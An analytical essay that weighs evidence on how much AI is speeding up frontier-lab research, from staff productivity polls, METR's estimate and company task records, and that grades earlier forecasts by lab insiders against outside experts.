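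In a small sample, a few enthusiasts can dominate the average. If five people report gains of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 50 times, the average is 12 but the median is 3. Something similar happened in an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, where the median gain was 2 times and the average more than 3, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. For the October polls, the median would be more useful than the average.

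People also have to imagine what they would have done without AI, and they may count work that they would never have started. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish two projects in a week, one that would have taken her a week by hand and another that would have taken 11. She can honestly report that she did 12 weeks' work in one. But if the second project was a set of charts that nobody needed much, she would have skipped it without AI, and it was worth far less to the company than 11 weeks of her work.

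Under Redwood Research's stricter test, a fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic wouldn't care whether it kept its AI or lost it and had every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, Redwood thought one that large was very unlikely. This test doesn't count the 11 weeks of charts, because a company with extra hours would spend them on something better.

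Busy agents can also make progress feel faster than it is. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An employee who supervises a few dozen of them sees a lot of activity but can't easily tell how much of it leads to a better model.

METR found its interviews and surveys of lab staff consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though hard to interpret. Staff also said that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. That fits an earlier survey, from August 2025, in which Anthropic's engineers could completely hand over at most a fifth of their tasks (Shibu 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).

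The change from about 6 to about 12 may be more informative than either number. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion in both polls, the exaggeration cancels out, and their productivity really did double in a few months. This comparison is valid only if similar people answered the same question both times, and the users of a new, unreleased model may well be keener on AI than the users of the previous model.

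### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate answer about personal productivity would be weak evidence of the whole company's pace. In a hypothetical ten-week project, a researcher spends four weeks designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, and six weeks waiting while the experiments run on a fixed number of chips. AI shortens only the four weeks of her own work.

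| How many times faster she works | Her own work | Waiting | Whole project | Gain in overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 0.67 weeks | 6 weeks | 6.67 weeks | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 0.33 weeks | 6 weeks | 6.33 weeks | 1.58 times |
| Unlimited | None | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.67 times |

A researcher who works 12 times as fast finishes the project only about 1.6 times as fast. Going from 6 to 12 times as fast saves her a third of a week. She could start other projects while she waits, but they would need the same chips.

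AI can also shorten the wait for experiments, and the polls may not capture this. Suppose AI catches mistakes before an experiment starts and makes the code more efficient, so that the experiments take three weeks instead of six. The whole project then takes 3.33 weeks and goes three times as fast. The researcher would wait less, but she would not feel that she was working any faster.

People who model whole companies estimate how many times faster everyone would have to work for overall progress to be twice as fast. The estimates that Redwood discusses range from about 5 to about 40. They can be compared with the polls by assuming that each doubling of staff speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same amount. If working 8 times as fast doubles that pace, each of the three doublings of staff speed multiplies it by about 1.26. Working 12 times as fast is about 3.6 doublings, which makes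 progress about 2.3 times as fast.

The last column works backwards from the 1.7 times that METR's guess implies for AI's contribution alone, and shows how much faster staff would have to work to produce it.

| Staff speed needed to double progress | Progress if staff work 12 times as fast | Staff speed that would explain 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood) | 2.9 times | 3.4 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 2.3 times | 4.9 times |
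| 40 times (Anthropic, as Redwood reads it) | 1.6 times | 17 times |

Staff overstated their gain by a factor of more than three if Redwood's figure is right, and understated it if Anthropic's is. The people polled had no way to know which figure is right, because that depends on how scarce chips are across the company and how much good ideas matter compared with quick work. An employee could know exactly how much faster they work and still misjudge the company's pace by nearly a factor of two.

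### The trial in which developers misjudged their speed

METR's doubts about self-reports come largely from a trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

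An error of that size doesn't explain much of the gap between 12 and 1.9. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by about half (119 is about 1.5 times 80). If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same proportion, a reported 12 would really be 8. But the staff's error could easily be larger. The developers did some tasks without AI and could compare, while a lab researcher who has worked with agents every day for a year may barely remember how long things used to take.

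The trial tested tools that were old by the time most people read about it. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, accepted that AI might have slowed them down at the time but found it much harder to believe that newer models would, since these needed far less guidance. The participant had also kept some tasks out of the study because they felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and found large open-ended tasks hard to package for the study. AI may help most on these kinds of tasks.

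This problem grew when METR repeated the experiment. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

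A trial of this kind inside a lab would be better evidence than any poll, but it would have the same problem. The researchers who gain most from AI would be the least willing to work without it on half their tasks, and a lab racing its competitors would not want them to.

### What Anthropic said about its own speed

Anthropic's official statements have been more careful than its staff's answers. When it reported in June that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, it added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A METR note is titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The 8 is presumably the code figure, and its natural logarithm is about 2. A logarithm makes sense here if engineers write the most useful code first, so each further line adds less.

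Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this version put the best estimate of the speed-up just below 2x and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2x.

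METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

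The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It matters only because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling. This gives the company a reason to report a figure just below 2, though its coming share sale also gave it a reason to make its AI look powerful. Lab staff may therefore err in either direction. An engineer answering a casual poll may be tempted to boast, while the people who write a risk report know that a higher number could trigger new obligations.

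No published evidence shows that anyone deliberately skewed the August figure. The private report suggests that its writers, who were among the best-informed people at the company, did not know whether the speed-up was above or below 2.

Later estimates were higher. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave the figure of 1.7 that METR raised to 1.9 by counting unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In this case, staff who said they could feel the speed-up were closer to the truth than some careful outsiders, though their numbers were too crude to use.

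### The redactions

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages to redact. Their agreement let METR say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on the missing parts. METR published its conclusions in full, with a table describing the missing evidence as far as METR was allowed to. The missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident.

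The missing evidence matters most for the 80%, and METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he called this a trade-off, because helping other companies go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

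His argument is sound for details of training methods but weaker for summary numbers. OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, and this doesn't seem to have shown competitors how to build them. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace. Anthropic could presumably publish the median answers to its staff polls, or how fast the computing power for its experiments has grown, without revealing how it trains its models, though the growth figure might interest competitors.

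Mowshowitz would have liked fewer cuts but thinks the report was worth having despite them. He backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the full report without competitors seeing it. If nobody leaked it, this would address McCandlish's concern better than publication.

### Naam's evidence from real tasks

METR's 2025 trial also produced an example of Naam's objection that benchmarks leave out the mess of real work. When METR gave an AI agent a few of the developers' tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

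For his own comparison, Naam uses company records of how often AI succeeds at actual tasks from staff. OpenAI published monthly data for January to July in September 2026 and extended them in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon. From these, he estimates 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google for an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

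Naam estimates time horizons from test scores, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that rule, the horizon should be roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as in its records, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as in its records.

Some of this gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who knows the code well can be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten reduces the gaps to factors of about three and four, or roughly two doublings. If horizons double every four months, real work would lag about eight months behind the tests. But if the horizon in OpenAI's records keeps growing as slowly as it did between June and October, the gap will widen and can't be expressed as a fixed number of months.

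AI can save people a lot of time without being reliable. Suppose a researcher gives an agent tasks that would each take her an hour, and spends ten minutes per task writing the request and checking the result. If the agent fails half the time and she then does the task herself, she spends 40 minutes per task on average, which makes her 1.5 times as fast. If it succeeds 80% of the time, she spends 22 minutes and is 2.7 times as fast. She can also run several agents at once. A horizon measured in minutes is therefore compatible with a large productivity gain and with METR's estimate, especially since Anthropic's staff said AI helped mostly by assisting them.

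This reply depends on quick checking. If the researcher needs 40 minutes to confirm a result, the agent that succeeds half the time slows her down, because each task takes 70 minutes on average.

The reply also does not defend forecasts that need AI to work alone for months, such as the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder. Naam's data are a much bigger problem for those forecasts than for METR's claim about the present. The data also come from other companies. Anthropic says that Claude's success rate on its hardest and vaguest coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If accurate, that would count against Naam's argument, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that the company's figures are unaudited and came out days after it filed to go public.

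The horizon in OpenAI's records may be growing slowly partly because staff make harder requests over time. As people come to trust a model, they give it vaguer and more difficult work, so its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while the model improves. OpenAI could check this by saving a few hundred real requests from one month and running every later model on them. If the horizon on those requests grew about as fast as it does on METR's tests, harder requests would explain the slow growth. If it didn't, Naam would be right about the trend as well as the level.

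## How earlier forecasts by lab staff turned out

It is hard to check how accurately staff perceive a speed-up, but anyone can check a forecast once its deadline has passed. Most forecasts of automated AI researchers name 2027 or later, so the forecasts that have come due are mostly about smaller steps, such as how much code AI writes or how long it can work alone.

Many of these forecasts were vague, so the result often depends on who grades them. The broadest collection is Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that favours specific, near-term forecasts because they are quick to grade. Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum grade *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay of forecasts. Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026) was written in March with help from Claude, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which was partly written by AI,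 followed some months later. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) records Kokotajlo going through his own 2021 scenario with an interviewer.

The table lists twelve forecasts, in roughly chronological order, by OpenAI and by people who worked at a frontier lab at some point.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2021, before joining OpenAI | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | 2026 | Right | Kokotajlo and Collier |
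| Aschenbrenner, June 2024, after leaving OpenAI | AI revenue at a yearly rate of $100 billion | Mid-2026 | $60 billion at best by March 2026 | Harris |
| Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong | Taylor |
| Aidan McLau (at OpenAI in 2025), 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model "solves a millennium prize math problem" | End of 2025 | Wrong | Taylor |
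| Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Wrong | Taylor |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not at Anthropic by May 2026 | Anthropic's own figures |
| Miles Brundage, 2025, after leaving OpenAI | AI that "could cause a very serious incident" | End of 2025 | Probably wrong | Taylor |
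| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | Models that "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Right at a 50% success rate, wrong at 80% | METR's tests |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Right, and too cautious | No formal grader |
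| Zuckerberg (Meta), early 2026 | Faster progress in AI agents | Not stated | "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" | Zuckerberg |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026, after leaving OpenAI | Under 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7 times | November 2026 | Probably happened | METR's estimate |

Seven of the twelve expected too much of AI, and two expected too little.

### Amodei and the share of code

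Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he qualified it by saying programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. He expected programmers to be more productive until AI took over those parts too.

Taylor marked Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code as false "in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines would be the wrong measure anyway. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but he was probably wrong even about Anthropic, which put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

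Amodei was right that Claude's share would rise, though. It was in the low single digits at the start of 2025. A forecast in March 2025 that it would reach 40% by the following spring would have seemed more reasonable than his but been less accurate.

Amodei judges his own record generously. He told Patel in 2026 that the technology had progressed "about as I expected", give or take a year or two, though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the direction coding took. A two-year margin would cover almost any disagreement among people who expect automated AI researchers between 2027 and 2029.

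### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its October 2025 goal of building an automated AI research intern. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does tasks chosen by people, which can be as long as a few days' work for an experienced researcher.

OpenAI's evidence includes records of the tasks its researchers give agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, because a human intern who needed help once a day would be doing well. But the definition also covers tasks several times as long, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Naam estimates from the company's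 records that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, which suggests a much less capable intern.

Meeting a goal is also weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast, since OpenAI could move people and computing power towards the goal. A company that had narrowly missed could also have picked a slightly easier definition without outsiders noticing, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by leaving a sealed list of research tasks with an outside group such as METR in October 2025 and running its agents on them a year later. It can still do this for the automated researcher it plans for March 2028.

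### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a story of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and only later moved to OpenAI, so the scenario is good evidence of his own judgement but doesn't show that working at a lab helps people forecast.

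Some of his forecast was accurate. He wrote that by 2023 AI revenue would be high enough to recoup training costs within about a year. For 2025 he wrote that making models bigger would be out of fashion and that developers would instead have them "run longer" before answering, which fairly describes the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 and 2025. He expected AI assistants to become useful for serious work in 2026.

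Kokotajlo's scenario overestimated some changes and underestimated others. He expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, which didn't happen. He also expected AI-written propaganda to flood politics and the internet to split into separate territories for the left and the right, and he now thinks he was probably wrong about this. But he expected AI to match human experts at the board game Diplomacy only in 2025, and Meta's Cicero did so in 2022. He also expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and he told Collier that there were already billions.

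*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades the claims in Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 of the 35 claims were completely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. Alexander, another co-author, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that "He got it all right" before listing the exceptions. Kokotajlo's colleagues know the subject well, but they have a reason to want his record to look good. The same applies to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which the AI Futures Project grades its own later scenario.

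Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He wrote the scenario for a workshop on stories of this kind. He challenged critics to produce something from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The challenge is reasonable, but so few people wrote anything comparable that there is no way to tell how much of his success was luck.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Zuckerberg's missed forecast is unusual because Meta had already acted on it. In May 2026 the company laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI. On 2 July he told staff that AI agent development hadn't sped up as expected over the previous four months or more. Paul and Rozen report in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* that when executives planned the changes in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools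 such as Anthropic's Claude Code. At the time, Zuckerberg's top people worried that Meta would adapt too slowly.

Zuckerberg made the remark at an internal meeting, and it became public only because Reuters heard a recording. It's unclear how much he was talking about AI in general and how much about Meta's own use of it. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably by that autumn. Zuckerberg still expected larger benefits within three to six months, which puts his new deadline at the start of 2027.

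Musk also moved his deadline to the end of 2026. He had forecast that AI smarter than any single human would arrive in 2025, then said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure".

The other misses are harder to grade. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, forecast a dangerous capability rather than a disaster, so the lack of a disaster in 2025 doesn't quite prove him wrong. The two graders of *Situational Awareness* disagree about its clearest miss. Harris chose the revenue forecast, though in March the forecast period still had some months left. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* instead picks the claim that open-source models would fade. Of the eight predictions the scorecard grades, three were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were undecided or not yet due.

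### Forecasts that held up or were too cautious

Schrittwieser's forecast of models working alone for a full day came true on METR's tests at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%. Early in 2026, the best models reached about 12 hours at the 50% rate and only about four hours at 80%. His forecast, as Taylor quotes it, doesn't specify a rate.

OpenAI expected very small discoveries from AI in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". By autumn 2026 its models had produced hundreds of mathematical results, and Claude had helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis. At least in mathematics, the significant discoveries arrived about two years earlier than OpenAI had forecast.

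McLau was wrong about 2025 and about OpenAI's models, but a year later an AI system did help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis.

Karpathy's low opinion of coding agents in October 2025 lasted about two months, by his own account. Outsiders made similar mistakes. FutureSearch had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other *AI 2027* forecasters thought. In October 2025, after those forecasters had moved their dates later, FutureSearch took the change as light evidence that its own forecast was right. A year later, those forecasters moved their dates earlier than before. Neither change shows who was right, because nobody has built a superhuman coder yet.

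Kokotajlo's August forecast of how much AI would be speeding up progress by November is the clearest recent example of a forecast that was too low. This judgment relies on METR's estimate, and a better estimate could still reverse it.

### What outside experts expected

Outsiders have rarely answered the same questions as lab staff. The best evidence on outsiders comes from their forecasts of benchmark scores, which are easy to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel that includes some AI company staff about the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on results that came in after the survey closed, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially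 underestimating" progress.

Experts had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier study. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the best scores on three benchmarks by June 2025. Domain experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores AI achieved. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress even more.

Some outside forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median survey forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, partly because some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. The sceptic Gary Marcus was right that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

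Outside experts mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while lab staff often overestimated what it would do in the world. Both mistakes can happen because AI improves faster on tests than at real work. Without answers from both groups to the same questions, it's impossible to say which group understood AI better.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score of a probability forecast is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. If an insider gives an event a 60% chance and an outsider gives it 20%, the insider scores 0.16 and the outsider 0.64 if it happens, and they score 0.36 and 0.04 if it doesn't.

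| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |
| Outsider, 20% | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 |

One forecaster will look much better than the other however the event turns out, but a single event is weak evidence of who is more accurate. If the true chance was 60%, the insider's forecast was exactly right, yet the insider still gets the worse score four times in ten. Over many such questions, the insider scores better if the events happen more than 40% of the time.

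The domain experts' probabilities for the three AI benchmarks, treated as yes-or-no forecasts, have Brier scores of 0.62, 0.56 and 0.32, where lower is better. The average is 0.50, twice the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, superforecasters average 0.081 on questions about world events, and the best AI model tested, GPT-4.5, averages 0.101.

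The choice of deadline also affects the score. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the Riemann proof counts, that forecast scores 0.16, while McLau's 60% for 2025 scores 0.36. The experts score better even though McLau had a more accurate idea of the timing.

### Why the record can't rank the two groups

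Only two of the twelve forecasts in the table include a probability, McLau's 60% and Kokotajlo's "less than 4%". Kokotajlo's has a Brier score worse than 0.92 if METR's estimate is right. Ranking the two would suggest that bold forecasts are better, but two forecasts are too few to support that.

A useful comparison would need far more questions. Suppose an insider always says 60%, an outsider always says 50%, and the events happen 60% of the time. The insider would need about 260 independent questions to have a 95% chance of finishing with the better average score. But forecasts about AI aren't independent. When coding agents improved suddenly in December 2025, dozens of forecasts became more likely to come true at once.

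Forecasts that name early dates also fail first. Suppose one person predicts an event for 2025 and another for 2040, and it happens in 2027. In 2026, only the first forecast would have failed, even though it was off by two years and the second by 13. Most of the failed forecasts in the table named early dates, and Taylor points out that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI.

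People also remember forecasts selectively. Kokotajlo's scenario became famous because much of it came true, while few people reread the scenarios from 2021 that didn't. Some failed forecasts never become public. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few people he knows at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. He said many more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction for years, and that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". He may be right, but he is choosing which forecasts to count from memory, and his selection favors his own side.

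A better record would start with forecasts that are easy to score. For *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster chose two tasks in each of five areas, from video to mathematics: one that they estimated AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. They reviewed all ten in August. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Lab staff could publish lists like this every January, and outsiders could answer the same questions. At ten questions a year, though, it would take many years to tell which of two similarly skilled forecasters was better.

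## Whether insiders form one forecasting group

Comparing the forecasts of insiders and outsiders only makes sense if insiders can be treated as one group. The word "insider" covers an engineer who trains models at Anthropic, a recruiter at Meta and a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, yet headlines about what "AI insiders" expect present them as one source.

To form one forecasting group, frontier-lab staff would have to answer the same question, rely on much the same evidence, and give answers closer to one another's than to outsiders'. Their errors would also have to partly cancel, with some people guessing too early and others too late. Otherwise, the average of a thousand answers is hardly better than the average of a few.

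### The question and the evidence

Nobody seems to have asked staff at several labs to date the same milestone. Anthropic's poll asked 1,334 people the same questions, but they all worked for one company. Field and colleagues worked from one list of 14 core questions, but left participants to imagine what automated research would look like. Clark, Pachocki and Kokotajlo have publicly given dates for three different milestones. Asking about the same milestone would be the easiest condition to meet, since it needs only a shared questionnaire.

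People at the same lab share a lot of evidence that outsiders lack. Most AI research happens inside the frontier labs, and McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that this makes it hard for outsiders to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Staff may therefore see even a released model do things that customers never see.

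Most of this private evidence stays within each company. A Google DeepMind employee can't see Anthropic's training records, and probably knows only a little more about its unreleased models than a well-informed outsider does. The companies' data also suggest different rates of progress. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, while Naam interprets OpenAI's and Google's records as evidence of much slower change in real work. Employees of different labs could therefore disagree about "AI progress" even if each described their own company accurately.

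Insiders at all the labs do have public evidence in common, but outsiders have it too. One current lab scientist told Field and colleagues that, for their own planning, they simply assumed time horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as METR's published analysis suggested. An outsider could have made the same forecast from that analysis.

### Agreement among insiders

Lab staff tend to disagree with outsiders in the same direction, which is one argument for treating insiders as a single group. Anthropic's staff expect far more of AI by 2030 than the public does, and most current lab researchers in the interviews saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were divided. Field and colleagues found signs that people in similar organisations think alike.

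But the most prominent insiders' forecasts are years apart. In autumn 2025, Karpathy and Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, gave dates of about 2035 and 2030 for somewhat different milestones. Lifland, who had never worked at a frontier lab, gave 2035, which was closer to Karpathy's date than Kokotajlo's was.

A survey of researchers also suggests that type of employer is a poor predictor of a person's views. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

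| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Academics and industry staff in Field's survey differed by only 0.25 points on average on whether AGI is too far away to worry about. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.31, so two people typically differed several times as much as the two groups did. Safety researchers differed from both groups, but there were only about ten of them, and Field reached most of them through an AI safety fellowship. Only a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and the roughly 18 industry staff may have included few or no frontier-lab employees. The survey is therefore better evidence against treating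 "industry" as one group than against treating a single lab's staff as one.

Insiders' errors don't reliably cancel either. Of the twelve forecasts with known results made by OpenAI or people with lab experience, seven overestimated AI and two underestimated it. The twelve aren't a random sample, but if they are typical, an average of insiders' forecasts would also have overestimated AI.

Insiders are better understood as several groups, each made up of people who do similar work at one company. Staff who train models at Anthropic share evidence, colleagues and an employer, and could all answer the same question about when AI will do their job. A sales representative at Anthropic and a former Meta researcher have little in common besides being called insiders.

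### Selection, social influence and money

The staff of one lab might agree because the evidence they see is convincing. They might also agree because of who joined, because they listen to one another, or because they gain from a particular answer. People often call the last three explanations "bias", but each works differently and would leave different evidence.

Selection affects the mix of forecasts in a lab before anyone starts work there. Suppose 20 out of every 100 machine-learning researchers expect automated AI research by 2030, and they are four times as likely as the others to join a frontier lab. Half of the lab's recruits will then expect it by 2030, compared with a fifth of the field, although nobody has changed their mind or seen any private evidence. These numbers are invented, but lab participants described this process to Field and colleagues when they said that "deep believers"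 often leave academia for the labs.

Selection also happens when people leave. Sutskever left OpenAI and LeCun left Meta, and both now run companies that are looking for something beyond today's methods. Each such departure makes the remaining staff's views a little more uniform. Those views may still be right, since people may have joined a lab because they understood the technology better than those who stayed away. But part of any majority inside a lab already held its view before seeing information that outsiders lacked.

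Social influence affects staff after they join a lab. The interviews showed that lab leaders encourage talk of recursive self-improvement. One current lab scientist said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI join in, whereas someone at a university might fear losing funding for it. That fear may make academics sound more doubtful than they are.

Participants with international experience described similar local differences. A professor from China said that when they wrote about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people didn't think it was possible. The professor added that Chinese AI companies mostly want to use AI to make money. A PhD student contrasted European scepticism with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". Researchers in all these places can read the same papers, so local opinion probably explains part of the difference, though Field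 and colleagues call their international evidence speculative.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual, numerical questions and let some of them see others' answers before answering again. The answers moved closer together and participants grew more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. Lab staff discuss much harder questions and exchange real evidence, so talking to one another may well help them. Even so, growing agreement inside a lab isn't by itself a sign that its staff are getting closer to the truth.

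Financial interest can change what people say without changing what they think, or it may change both. Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, in what could be the largest share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The value of Google and Meta employees' shares depends on advertising as well as AI, so a difference between anonymous polls at these companies and at Anthropic would be one clue to how much financial interest matters. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration, which can't be explained by everyone at the company exaggerating to raise the share price.

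| Why staff might agree | When it acts | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before they join | Recruits already differ from researchers who stayed away |
| Social influence | After they join | Views depend on the team someone joins, even when all teams use the same models |
| Financial interest | Mainly when they speak | Public answers differ from anonymous ones, or change once people sell their shares |
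| Good private evidence | After they join | People who have seen more of the evidence make more accurate forecasts |

Nobody has published the data needed to separate these explanations. Social influence and good evidence are especially hard to tell apart, because both make new staff think more like their colleagues.

### What 1,334 opinions are worth

Any of these mechanisms, or shared evidence, can make people err in the same direction. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much this reduces the value of asking more people. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. The correlation is 0 when people's errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes the same error.

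Nobody has measured the average correlation between the errors of Anthropic's 1,334 respondents. If it were 0.3, the formula would give 1,334 ÷ (1 + 1,333 × 0.3), or about 3.3, so the poll would be equivalent to about three independent forecasters.

| People polled | Worth, if the correlation is 0.1 | Worth, if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
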